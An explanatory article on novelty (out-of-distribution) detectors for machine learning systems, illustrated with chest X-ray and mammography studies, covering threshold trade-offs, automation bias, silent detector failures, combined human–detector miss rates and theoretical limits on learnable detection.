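# Automated novelty scores and false confidence: automation bias and the limits of detector-based safety

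## Novelty scores, warning thresholds and automation bias

A novelty score measures how much an input appears to differ from an automated system's training data. Systems that learn from examples, such as programs that read medical images, often do worse on unfamiliar inputs but usually return an answer anyway. Engineers therefore add a novelty score and have the system warn a person when the score crosses a set threshold. How much this improves safety depends on how often the system fails to warn when it should and on how people interpret the absence of a warning.

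Suppose a hospital uses a model trained on chest X-rays of adults to read the X-ray of a child with a fever. A separate program scores the image for novelty, but the score falls just below the threshold, so no warning appears. The model reports a clear chest. The doctor knows the patient is a child but not whether the model works on children, and takes the missing warning to mean that it does. The doctor therefore trusts the report as much as one for an adult, and if the image does show pneumonia, treatment may be delayed until the child gets worse.

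The hospital is hypothetical, but researchers have measured most of what the example describes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control*, a study led by the US Food and Drug Administration, Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024) set a detector's limits on adult chest X-rays and then ran children's X-rays through it. It flagged 89.4% of them, so roughly one image in nine got no warning. Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, reviewed 20 studies and found that models trained on adults were less accurate on children in 18 of them. The largest drop was in finding lung nodules, where sensitivity fell from 68–100% in adults to 26–68% in children. Very few children appear in the data used to build such models. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging*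 reports that children account for under 1% of the images in one American collection of about 112,000.

### From a score to a safety procedure

An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when it comes from a different source or kind of data than the system's training examples. A *detector* is any automated component, such as a smoke alarm or a novelty scorer, that scores inputs or events and warns when the score crosses a threshold.

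Each input gets a single number as its novelty score. Somebody has to choose the warning threshold in advance, usually by looking at the scores of familiar inputs. Zamzmi and colleagues flagged any image whose score was more than three standard deviations from the average for familiar images. They note that an application needing a more sensitive alarm could use a limit of one or two. A score that crosses the threshold raises a warning, which needs a response. A person may review the case, or the system may refuse to answer or fall back on something simpler, as when a camera-based landing aid hands the approach back to the pilot. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe a plan that developers draw up at deployment to set the immediate action and the steps for repairing the cause. If an input stays under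 the threshold, none of this happens, and the model's answer looks just as it would for an ordinary case.

Two kinds of novelty score are common. The first uses the model's confidence. A classifier divides its confidence among the categories it was trained on, and the detector treats the input as novel if the largest share is small. *SABRE* (2026), a paper on choosing between detectors, describes this approach as the earliest and still the most cited. The second uses distance from the training examples. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, called its features, and the detector measures how far that list is from those of the training images.

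Confidence scores and distance scores both measure novelty indirectly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. It may label an aeroplane "dog" with high confidence if the aeroplane happens to have whatever feature separates dogs from cats. Distance scores have a related weakness, because training only on cats and dogs doesn't encourage a model to learn features that would set aeroplanes apart.

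Inputs can also be novel in different ways. In *covariate shift*, the inputs look different but the categories stay the same, as when a vision system trained on daytime images has to work at night. In *semantic shift*, new categories appear, as when a knee X-ray is sent to a system that reads chest X-rays. A child's chest X-ray is mostly a covariate shift, because pneumonia is still pneumonia, but the two kinds can overlap. In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial adult tool on children and show the image of a 4-year-old with a malformed cluster of vessels in the chest wall. The tool marked the abnormality correctly but labelled it as fluid and consolidated lung, because it had no category for the malformation. How much novelty a detector faces depends on the *deployment environment*, meaning the place, population, equipment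 and period in which people use the system.

### Misses and false alarms

A *miss* is a real problem that the detector doesn't flag, and a *false alarm* is a flag where there is no problem. *Sensitivity* is the share of real problems that the detector flags, and *specificity* is the share of cases without a problem that it doesn't flag. Moving the threshold raises one and lowers the other.

Agarwal and colleagues' study of children's chest X-rays shows how raising a warning threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Of the 958 images, 200 showed a relevant disease. The tool's score runs from 0 to 100 and measures suspicion of disease rather than novelty, but the same trade-off applies to novelty scores. At the maker's threshold of 15, the tool flagged 175 of the 200 diseased chests, a sensitivity of 87.5%, along with 134 of the 758 others. At 44.5, which the researchers calculated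 to be the best threshold for children, it flagged 160 of the diseased chests and about 58 of the others. The higher threshold therefore produced 15 more misses and some 76 fewer false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a miss does and how many false alarms the staff will tolerate. The researchers' formula, which maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity, takes no account of either.

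Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a detector scores a random novel input above a random familiar one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *A knee cannot have lung disease* (2022), a widely used chest X-ray classifier with no added detector scored 0.5 at separating chest X-rays from foreign images, while a distance score reached 0.982. The second figure summarises performance over every possible threshold, but a hospital uses only one threshold. The figure also applies only to the images tested. *SABRE* questions the common assumption that a detector that does well on a benchmark will do as well in use.

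### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Sensitivity to novelty is only a proxy for whether the model's answer is right, which is what the doctor cares about. The tool that Agarwal and colleagues tested had European clearance only from the age of 14, so nearly every child in the study lay outside its intended use. It still separated diseased from healthy chests with an AUROC of 0.94. In *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, adult software found only 67.2% of abnormalities across 2,273 X-rays of patients up to 18, but 86.4% once the researchers excluded enlarged hearts and children aged two or under. The problem is concentrated in the youngest children. If a teenager's X-ray falls below the novelty threshold because it looks like an adult's, the model may still read it well. Some of the misses that Zamzmi and colleagues counted could therefore be harmless,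 but a detection rate alone cannot show whether they are.

The reverse case, in which a familiar-looking input gets a wrong answer, is more worrying because a novelty score is unlikely to flag it. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that a trained classifier often gets some of its own training examples wrong. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign reader for the European market. It is not intended to read Chinese signs, but it may also have failed to learn one of the signs in its training set.

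Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, conclude that developers should judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it stops. In their experiments, ranking monitors by how well they spotted novelty did not identify the one best at catching errors. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), who include several of the same researchers, keep both novelty monitors and error monitors in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They add a third kind that checks the stated operating conditions, because each kind covers risks that the others can miss. Even if a perfect novelty detector raises no alarm, then, we can conclude only that the input resembles the training data.

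### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than the available evidence warrants. The term comes from 1990s research by the psychologist Linda Skitka, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, at NASA's Ames Research Center. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on that work, distinguishes two kinds of mistake. An *omission error* is failing to act on a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. A *commission error* is following an automated warning or instruction that other evidence contradicts. The doctor who accepts the clear report on the feverish child makes an omission error. *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?*, from Cincinnati Children's, reports that models trained on adult X-rays wrongly flagged enlarged hearts in healthy children, most often in those under two. A doctor who ordered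 treatment because of such a flag, despite a normal examination, would be making a commission error.

Later definitions tend to emphasise commission errors. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes people favouring a system's output or suggestion even when other information contradicts it. That wording does not fit a missed warning well, because the detector has made no suggestion and the contradictory information may be something nobody has looked for.

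It is reasonable to place some trust in a detector when it gives no warning. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, explain why using signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how to tell signals from noise. Like the detector, the person using it has a cutoff, a level of suspicion above which they act. A warning from a reliable detector should lower that cutoff, and the absence of a warning should raise it. A doctor who relaxes a little when no warning appears is therefore behaving correctly, and shows bias only by relaxing more than the detector's record of misses justifies.

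Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished two responses to a warning system. *Compliance* is acting when a warning sounds, and *reliance* is not acting because none has sounded. Both terms describe behaviour without implying a fault. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* prefers them to "trust" because an observer can record what people do without guessing at what they feel. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2013), in *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning*, found that the share of warnings that were correct affected both reliance and compliance, so false alarms also change how people respond when no warning sounds.

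Omission errors are more dangerous than commission errors for a procedure that depends on a detector. Commission errors may be just as frequent, and Skitka found many of them in the laboratory, but a false warning at least brings the case to someone who can examine it and overrule the detector. Staff spend their attention on flagged cases, so missed cases get the least scrutiny, and unless the harm surfaces later, no one learns of the miss. People then lack the feedback they need to correct their reliance on the detector, which can earn a good reputation while missing a great deal.

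### Silent failures

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the underlying difficulty in chemical plants and cockpits. People cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour, so the plant needs automatic alarms. But if the alarm system has behaved acceptably for a long time, operators will not notice when it stops working properly. Making them keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge suggested "alarms on alarms" where necessary, and argued that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

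In a *silent failure*, by contrast, the detector fails with no change that its users can see, so "no warning" looks the same as "no problem". This can happen in at least three ways.

A detector may run normally while its score does not reflect the problem. In another test, Zamzmi and colleagues tried to flag CT images sliced in the wrong plane. One version of their detector used features from an autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to compress images and rebuild them. The features of wrong and right slices lay about equally far from those of the training images, so this version caught 1.4% of the wrong slices with one distance measure and 0.3% with another. It also raised almost no false alarms, so anyone who checked only those would have judged it reliable. Versions trained on labelled slices of both kinds caught over 96%, but their training required examples of the problem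 in advance.

If the detector stops or returns no valid score, the software around it may treat the gap as "normal". A programmer can cause this by accident, because in most programming languages, checking whether an invalid number is above the threshold returns "false", so no warning appears. If the software instead releases the model's answer only when a valid score is below the threshold, the same fault holds up the work, and people will notice it.

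People may also switch off or ignore a working detector, and colleagues and managers who assume that somebody is acting on its warnings will not notice. False alarms are the usual explanation. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) describes a tired operator in a security team who ignores a display after too many of them. The evidence is mixed. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings in an experiment that included false alarms, whether overall reliability was high or low, but the same paper cites simulator studies in which compliance held steady across different false alarm rates. Where false alarms do lead people to ignore warnings, lowering the threshold can only partly make up for a weak score, because it produces more false alarms and so gives people more reason to ignore the detector.

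Silent failures give no sign, so somebody has to look for them. In an *unflagged audit*, staff check a random sample of the cases that the detector let through. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* proposes a similar check for security teams, in which the software records everything it handles alone and people must periodically review a sample. In a *seeded test*, somebody inserts a known problem into normal work to see whether the detector and the people catch it. Bainbridge had a reservation about a related idea, making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. A seeded problem that the detector catches should not reduce trust in this way, but a missed one probably will reduce it somewhat, and the people running the test then have to decide how much of the lost trust the detector deserved.

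## What an absent warning tells you: probability and combined error

The reassurance a missing warning should give depends on how common novel inputs are, what share of them the detector flags, and how often it flags familiar inputs by mistake. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are novel, and its detector flags 90% of the novel inputs and 5% of the rest. These figures and the human error rates used later are illustrative.

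The detector flags 90 of the 100 novel inputs and misses 10. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so only about 15% of its 585 warnings are correct. Of the 9,415 inputs that get no warning, 10 are novel, so the chance that an unflagged input is novel is about 0.11%. That is roughly a ninth of the 1% chance without the detector, and it is reasonable to rely on the absence of a warning.

Now suppose the hospital or factory moves its detector to a new environment, where the detector's sensitivity falls to 30% and nothing else changes.

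| | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Novel inputs flagged | 90 | 30 |
| Novel inputs let through | 10 | 70 |
| Familiar inputs flagged | 495 | 495 |
| Total warnings | 585 | 525 |
| Share of warnings that are true | 15.4% | 5.7% |
| Chance that an unflagged input is novel | 0.11% | 0.74% |

The detector lets through seven times as many novel inputs, but staff see only 60 fewer warnings. The drop is only about a tenth because most warnings were false alarms, and those continue. Staff who record the outcome of every warning could notice that fewer are true. But they would see almost the same thing if the detector still worked as well as before and novel inputs had become a third as common, which would be an improvement.

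A new environment may well bring more novel inputs, which makes the total number of warnings even less useful. If the share of novel inputs rises to 3% while sensitivity falls to 30%, the detector gives 575 warnings, almost exactly the old number. The chance that an unflagged input is novel is then 2.2%, about twice the chance that any given input was novel in the old environment without a detector.

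### Adding the person's misses

The novel inputs that the detector lets through do harm only if the person misses them too. Let *s* be the detector's sensitivity, *f* the share of flagged problems that the person misses, and *q* the share of unflagged problems that the person misses. A fraction *s* of problems reach the person with a warning and the remaining 1 − *s* without one, so the combined miss rate is

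M = s·f + (1 − s)·q

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies this formula to breast cancer screening. A program marks suspicious areas on an X-ray, and a specialist, called a reader, decides whether to recall the patient for tests.

Suppose each of the 100 novel inputs is a problem that a person should catch, and that without a detector they miss 20. With the detector, they miss 5% of flagged problems, because a warning makes them look carefully, and 60% of unflagged ones. At a sensitivity of 90%, they miss 4.5 of the 90 flagged problems and 6 of the 10 unflagged ones, so the overall miss rate, M, is 10.5%, about half the unaided rate. At a sensitivity of 30%, they miss 1.5 of the 30 flagged problems and 42 of the 70 unflagged ones, so M is 43.5%, more than double the unaided rate.

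Somewhere in between, the detector makes no difference. Writing *u* for the unaided miss rate and setting M equal to it gives

s = (q − u) / (q − f) = (0.60 − 0.20) / (0.60 − 0.05) ≈ 0.73

Below a sensitivity of about 73%, the person would catch more problems with the detector switched off.

The break-even point depends heavily on *q*. If the person missed only 20% of unflagged problems, the same as their unaided rate, M would be 6.5% at the higher sensitivity and 15.5% at the lower one, and the detector could not do net harm at any sensitivity. If the person never examines an unflagged input, *q* is 100%. M is then 14.5% at a sensitivity of 90%, which is still below the unaided rate, but the break-even point rises to 84%, so complete reliance is better than no detector only while sensitivity stays above that level.

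Strigini and colleagues point out that improving the detector alone cannot bring M below *f*, so people would still miss 5% of problems in this example even with a perfect detector. They add that *f* and *q* may shift when the detector changes, since readers might pay less attention as a tool gets better. In screening, though, cancers are rare and the tool misses few of them, so readers may never see enough misses to notice a change in the miss rate. The example also assumes that readers don't react to such a change, since it keeps *q* at 60% while sensitivity collapses.

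### Why the two miss rates cannot simply be multiplied

Multiplying a detector's miss rate by a person's, as if the two were independent, usually understates the share of problems they miss together. If the detector misses 10% of problems and the person misses 20%, the product is only 2%. That figure leaves out the flagged problems that the person wrongly dismisses, which account for 4.5 of the 10.5 percentage points in the example. It also assumes that people do as well on unflagged problems as on problems in general. They usually do worse, partly because a missing warning changes how they search and partly because the problems the detector misses tend to be hard for people too.

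A person and a detector can tend to miss the same problems even when the person never sees the detector's output. For a person and a detector that search separately, Strigini and colleagues write the chance that both miss a problem as the product of the two average miss rates plus a covariance. The covariance is positive when problems that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other, and negative when each tends to catch what the other misses. Multiplying the average miss rates gives the right answer only when the covariance is zero.

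Data from a mammography trial suggest that the overlap between readers' errors and a detection tool's errors can be large. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, divided 60 cancers into 45 easy ones and 15 difficult ones, which at least half of the trial's 50 readers had missed when working unaided. The 44 less discriminating readers missed 10% of the easy cancers and 71% of the difficult ones. That gap is expected, because difficulty was defined by readers' misses. But the definition did not involve the detection tool, which also missed more of the difficult cancers (73%) than the easy ones (18%).

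Across all 60 cancers, these readers missed about 25% on average and the tool missed about 32%. Multiplying these rates gives 8%, but multiplying them within each group and then averaging gives about 14%. The paper gives the number of cancers the tool marked correctly as 41 in one table and 45 in another. Even if all four extra cancers were difficult ones, the tool would still have missed 47% of the difficult cancers.

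Shared difficulty also affects which improvements are worth making. Strigini and colleagues give an example with invented but realistic figures, in which 90% of cancers are easy to detect, the rest are difficult, and readers using the tool miss 18.9% overall. Cutting the tool's misses on easy cancers tenfold lowers the readers' overall miss rate only to 18.7%, while the same cut on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. The tool's misses made little difference on easy cancers, where readers missed 18% when the tool missed and 14% when it didn't. On difficult cancers, readers missed 90% when the tool missed and 40% when it didn't. If a developer reports only average sensitivity, a buyer can't tell these two improvements apart.

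An average can also hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, warn that an aid might reduce the risk for the average patient but increase it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group. In the running example, the detector's 90% sensitivity could be an average of 95% for most patients and 40% for a group that accounts for one in eleven problems. M is still 10.5% overall, but it is 38% for the smaller group. That is nearly twice the unaided rate, assuming that people would miss 20% of that group's problems without the detector.

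Because unflagged problems are often harder, the gap between *q* and *f* overstates how much the detector influences people. Strigini and colleagues, who use the same gap to measure influence, make this point about their own measure. If a class of cases includes some that are easy for both the person and the tool and others that are hard for both, their answers will match even if the person ignores the tool. Measuring the influence itself requires people to judge the same unflagged problems with and without the detector.

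For the same reason, 43.5% may be too high for the new environment. Some of the 60 problems that the detector has begun to miss could be obvious to a person. If that brought *q* down to 40%, M would be 29.5%, which is still worse than working unaided.

### A threshold for the detector or for the pair

So far the example has kept the warning threshold fixed. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, used signal detection theory to ask where engineers should set it when a person works with the detector, as in a cockpit or a power plant's control room. They modelled the person and the detector as monitoring two noisy, partially correlated channels, with some of the noise common to both. After a warning, the person examines the data and confirms or rejects the detector's decision.

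Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the detector the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold does not give the best performance for the person and detector together, because their combined performance depends strongly on how the person monitors. They concluded that designers could gain a great deal by choosing the threshold to suit the person's workload.

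Suppose engineers lower the threshold in the running example until the detector flags 98% of novel inputs and 20% of familiar ones. Warnings rise from 585 to 2,078, and fewer than one in twenty are correct. Staff hurrying through them might miss 20% of flagged problems instead of 5%. With *q* still at 60%, M is 20.8%. That is about twice the earlier figure and slightly worse than having no detector, even though the detector now misses only 2% of problems.

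### How a missing warning leads to an omission error

The formula takes *q* as given. A 2009 paper by Alberdi and colleagues examines why people using an aid miss things they would have caught without it. The paper draws on the literature and on work with mammogram readers. On films where the detection tool placed no marks, readers who had the tool caught 33% of the cancers, while an equivalent group without it caught 54%, according to *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues. In the 2009 paper, Alberdi and colleagues describe three routes to an omission error and say that there may be others.

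In reduced search, a person stops looking before examining everything. They may have learned from experience that unflagged areas rarely contain anything. The warnings themselves can also reduce search. Radiologists try to work out why each mark is there, and a sensitive tool produces many false marks, which leaves too little time for the rest of the image. The tool can then cause people to miss problems even if they don't rely on it at all. They can even miss a problem the tool has flagged, if the correct mark is among many obviously false ones and they dismiss the whole cluster.

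Readers can also misuse the prompts by treating them as a diagnosis. The mammography tool's designers meant its marks only to draw attention, and the procedure told readers not to reverse a decision to recall a patient because a mark was missing. A reader who does so gives the tool's output more weight than its designers intended. Alberdi and colleagues call this explicit misuse because the reader could in principle recognise it.

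The third route, a raised threshold for acting without a prompt, is much harder to see. Working alone, a reader who notices a doubtful shadow might recall the patient to be safe. Knowing that the tool's marks are still to come, the same reader might provisionally decide against a recall and let that decision stand if no mark appears. This reader has followed the procedure, has never reversed a decision because of the tool, and may be unaware that their threshold has changed.

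Readers can have a good reason to raise the threshold. If a screening clinic recalls too many patients, it can no longer cope with the real cancers. If the tool leads readers to recall more people, some of them healthy, they may compensate by requiring stronger evidence where the tool has left no mark. They can overdo this, or miss particular cancers they would once have caught, even while missing fewer overall.

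These routes need different remedies. Requiring readers to record a verdict before they see the marks makes it harder to skip the search. However, it also adds work, which could make matters worse if time pressure was the cause, and it doesn't stop readers from recording a more lenient verdict because they know the marks are coming.

### Is it irrational to rely on silence?

Researchers have often attributed omission errors to *complacency*, a contented lack of vigilance that leads people to stop checking. Skitka and colleagues interpreted their laboratory results this way. Alberdi and colleagues object that nobody has agreed what complacency is or how to measure it, and that using the term blames the operator for what may be a fault in the tool. They argue that much of the behaviour is either rational or happens without trust in the machine.

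The running example supports the first part of that argument. Suppose a thorough check takes two minutes and always reveals whether an input is novel. Finding a novel input then takes about 13 minutes of checking among flagged inputs and about 31 hours among unflagged ones. A person with other work to do could justify spending those 31 hours only if a miss would have very serious consequences. Alberdi and colleagues call reliance based on sound reasoning of this kind "normative reliance". They also cite Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, who argue that operators may know an aid is unreliable and still choose to depend on it so they can keep their attention for other tasks.

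In mammography, the absence of marks can be more informative than a mark. The handbook chapter mentions a study in which the tool placed an average of 2.06 marks per case, so most healthy patients probably had at least one. If the tool marks 90% of patients with cancer and, say, 75% of those without, a mark multiplies the odds of cancer by only 1.2, while the absence of any mark divides them by 2.5. Alberdi and colleagues therefore say in the chapter that telling readers to ignore missing marks may be "normatively incorrect", because readers would be discarding useful evidence. They accept that ignoring missing marks could be a simple rule of thumb, but doubt that readers could follow it, since their reactions may be involuntary.

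The mammogram readers said they mistrusted the tool but still showed signs of automation bias. The 2009 paper suggests that having a tool available can weaken a person's sense of responsibility, much as people make less effort when they work in a group. It also suggests that when a case is very uncertain and people have no better source of information, they will use whatever they have.

Evidence also supports the complacency account. Skitka's team told participants that the aid was imperfect and that the other instruments were 100% reliable, but many still followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it. Saving effort might explain why someone fails to look at an instrument, but not why someone who has read it correctly would still side with the aid. Mammogram readers had no fully reliable instrument to consult, so the laboratory result doesn't show that their reliance was equally unreasonable.

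Other findings fit both accounts. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, which is also when checking the automation would most disrupt other work. It found complacency in both experts and novices, and concluded that practice alone does not remove it. Complacency would persist in this way whether it is a bias that practice alone can't correct or a sensible habit that practice gives people no reason to drop.

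People rely more on an aid when it is more reliable, though they can still rely on it too much. In *Automated decision aids*, an aid that was 95% reliable influenced participants' choices more than one that was 75% reliable, and participants trusted it more. The researchers fitted a model in which evidence builds up until it is strong enough to trigger a decision. Participants mainly treated the weaker aid's output as advice, whereas the stronger aid's output fed directly into the evidence for a choice.

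Probability theory can show when a doctor relies too much on a missing warning. At a sensitivity of 90%, a missing warning multiplies the odds that an input is novel by 0.10/0.95, or roughly a tenth, whatever the odds were before. Suppose a doctor has noticed something that puts the chance of novelty at 50%. If the detector is as sensitive to this input as to others, the missing warning lowers that chance to about 9.5%. A doctor who treats the input as safely familiar, as if the chance were still 0.11%, is relying on the detector too much. If the doctor knows that the patient is a child and that the model was trained only on adults, the image is certainly novel and the missing warning is irrelevant.

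Some reliance is irrational by this standard, most clearly that of Skitka's participants, but the most dangerous situation in the running example can arise even when the staff are rational. When the detector's sensitivity falls to 30%, finding a novel input among the unflagged ones takes about four and a half hours of checking instead of 31, so checking becomes far more worthwhile. The staff have little way of knowing this, because the number of warnings has hardly changed. They keep relying on the detector as much as they did when that was reasonable, and urging them to be more vigilant would not reveal that it has got worse.

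In the handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues criticise many researchers' assumption that users will learn an aid's weaknesses with experience, calling it one-sided and over-optimistic. With experience, readers will learn that the tool can fail, but also that it is usually right, and so they may come to rely on a missing mark. They will most easily recognise the tool's mistakes on the kinds of case they already read well, where they need its help least.

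## Theoretical limits on detecting unfamiliar inputs

In the running example, the detector's sensitivity was 90% in one environment and 30% in another. Developers can measure sensitivity only on novel inputs that somebody has collected. For all other novel inputs, they would need a theoretical guarantee. Statistical learning theory provides one for ordinary classifiers. Given enough training examples, a program that selects from a family of rules that is not too flexible will find one that performs nearly as well as the best in the family. This holds for any source of inputs, as long as the new inputs come from the same source as the training examples.

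Novelty detection breaks the first of those conditions by definition. Developers have a sample of familiar inputs and nothing else. In use, a share α of the inputs comes from some other source, and the detector has to flag those and leave the rest alone. If R_in is the share of familiar inputs that it wrongly flags and R_out is the share of novel inputs that it misses, its overall error rate is

R = (1 − α)·R_in + α·R_out

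Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, call detection *learnable* if some training method, given enough familiar examples, can bring R as close as desired to the best rate its family of rules allows. Their version of R also counts mistakes in labelling the familiar inputs. The method has to succeed for every pair of familiar and novel sources under consideration, so whether detection is learnable depends on which pairs are considered.

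### Why no detector works against everything

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection without assumptions about which novel sources matter. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) restates the result for detectors that reduce each input to one number. Many different inputs share each number, so a new source can produce different inputs with the same distribution of scores. For example, a score might ignore which side of an X-ray the technician's marker is on, and at every score half the familiar images might have it on the left. If a new clinic's images differ only in always having the marker on the left, their scores have the same distribution as those of the familiar images, and the detector's AUROC is 0.5. This difference is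 harmless, but the same construction works for anything else the score ignores.

No detector can be perfect when some novel inputs look exactly like familiar ones. Suppose 10% of familiar inputs and 10% of novel ones look exactly alike, and the detector separates the rest perfectly. If it flags the lookalikes, it wrongly flags 10% of familiar inputs, and if it doesn't, it misses 10% of novel ones. When 1% of inputs are novel, flagging the lookalikes gives an overall error rate of 9.9%, and not flagging them gives 0.1%. When 90% are novel, the error rates are 1% and 9%. Developers can't work out which rule is better from familiar examples alone, because those examples carry no information about α, the proportion of inputs that are novel.

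Fang and colleagues express this as the condition that a problem is learnable only if a single rule can reach the lowest possible R_in and the lowest possible R_out at once. A detector that never warns has an R_in of zero, and one that always warns has an R_out of zero, but no rule achieves both when the familiar and novel sources overlap. The set of all possible pairs of sources includes overlapping pairs, so detection is not learnable over that set for any family of rules containing more than one way of dividing inputs into familiar and novel. AUROC does not depend on α, but they prove that a similar result holds for it because the ranking that works best against one overlapping source can be wrong for another.

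Fang and colleagues found that detection is not learnable even for pairs of sources that never produce the same input, if three conditions hold: the family of rules has limited flexibility, every possible input would be flagged by at least one rule, and the rules can accept an unlimited number of inputs as familiar. Neural networks of a fixed size generally meet these conditions when the number of possible inputs is infinite. The first condition, limited flexibility, makes learning possible in ordinary classification.

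That left open whether a more flexible family would help. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) allowed any rule and let the number of training examples vary from case to case, with no upper limit fixed in advance. Detection was still unlearnable when the only assumption was that familiar and novel sources don't overlap. Any finite sample leaves gaps between the examples, and a novel source could occupy any of them. A detector may flag most familiar inputs if it flags everything in the gaps, or miss every novel input if it accepts everything there.

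There is a proof that no method can guarantee an error rate below α(1 − α) in all cases, where α is the fraction of inputs that are novel. If 1% of inputs are novel, this limit is 0.99%, only slightly below the 1% error rate of a detector that never gives a warning.

Their result also refuted a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that limited flexibility would be enough as long as some rule in the family made no errors. In the counterexample, each rule accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one, and novel inputs always fall on the same number. The rule that excludes that number makes no errors. But each familiar example eliminates only one candidate for the number, so infinitely many remain after any finite number of examples.

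### Restrictions that make detection learnable

The positive results come from ruling out some of the troublesome sources. The simplest restriction is that every novel input lies more than some known distance from every familiar one. The detector can then accept anything within that distance of a training example and flag the rest. It never misses a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples cover more of the familiar region. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that this works and also study weaker restrictions.

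| What is known about the sources | Learnable if the sample size can vary by case? | Learnable with one sample size for all cases? |
|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known width separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one of them changes gradually | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
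| They do not overlap, and the familiar region is convex (it has no dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| As above, and the familiar inputs are not concentrated on the region's edge or on isolated points | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

The restriction on density is the most interesting because it allows novel inputs to lie right next to familiar ones. If the density of familiar inputs can only change gradually, it must fall towards zero before the novel region begins. Few familiar inputs then lie near the boundary, so the detector can flag everything near it with few false alarms. Fang and colleagues had left the theory of such near cases open.

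Fang and colleagues give other conditions. If the detector is a neural network and familiar and novel sources don't overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition in principle, but a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has about 10^7,398 possible values, so the theorem gives little practical assurance that detection will work. If there are finitely many possible familiar sources, detection is learnable exactly when each of them has a single rule that comes close to the best result both on familiar inputs and on every permitted novel source.

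Familiar data alone cannot confirm that the chosen restriction holds, so someone must know this from another source. For example, a thousand adult chest X-rays contain no information about how far the nearest novel image will be from them. Collecting more unlabelled inputs during use does not remove the need for such an assumption. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves this for detectors that update themselves in use. An unlabelled stream can look the same whether the familiar inputs have drifted or novel ones have arrived, so without a further assumption no method can both guarantee a false alarm rate and keep full sensitivity.

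### What the common scores measure

The theorems cover every possible method. Li and colleagues, whose cat and dog classifier appeared earlier, argue more narrowly that the methods engineers use in practice measure something other than whether an input comes from a different source.

The standard confidence score is the *maximum softmax probability*. A classifier computes a raw score f_k for each category k, converts these scores into shares that add up to one, and takes the largest:

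s(x) = max_k [ exp(f_k) / Σ_c exp(f_c) ]

With three categories and raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, the largest share is 94%. With three equal scores it is 33%, the lowest possible. The formula measures how far one known category's score exceeds the others. A low value may mean that the input is novel or that it is familiar but ambiguous. Li and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, some of which show several objects. Confidence scores separated these familiar photographs from novel ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

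The standard distance score uses the *Mahalanobis distance*, which takes account of how widely each feature normally varies:

s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Here e(x) is the list of features the network computes just before its final layer, μ_c is the average list for category c, and Σ describes how the features vary, individually and together, within categories. If one feature has a standard deviation of 2 and an unrelated one has 0.5, a difference of 2 from the average adds 1 to the squared distance for the first and 16 for the second. The formula measures how unusual the features are for the nearest known category. Both scores are high for inputs that seem familiar, so the detector warns when they are low.

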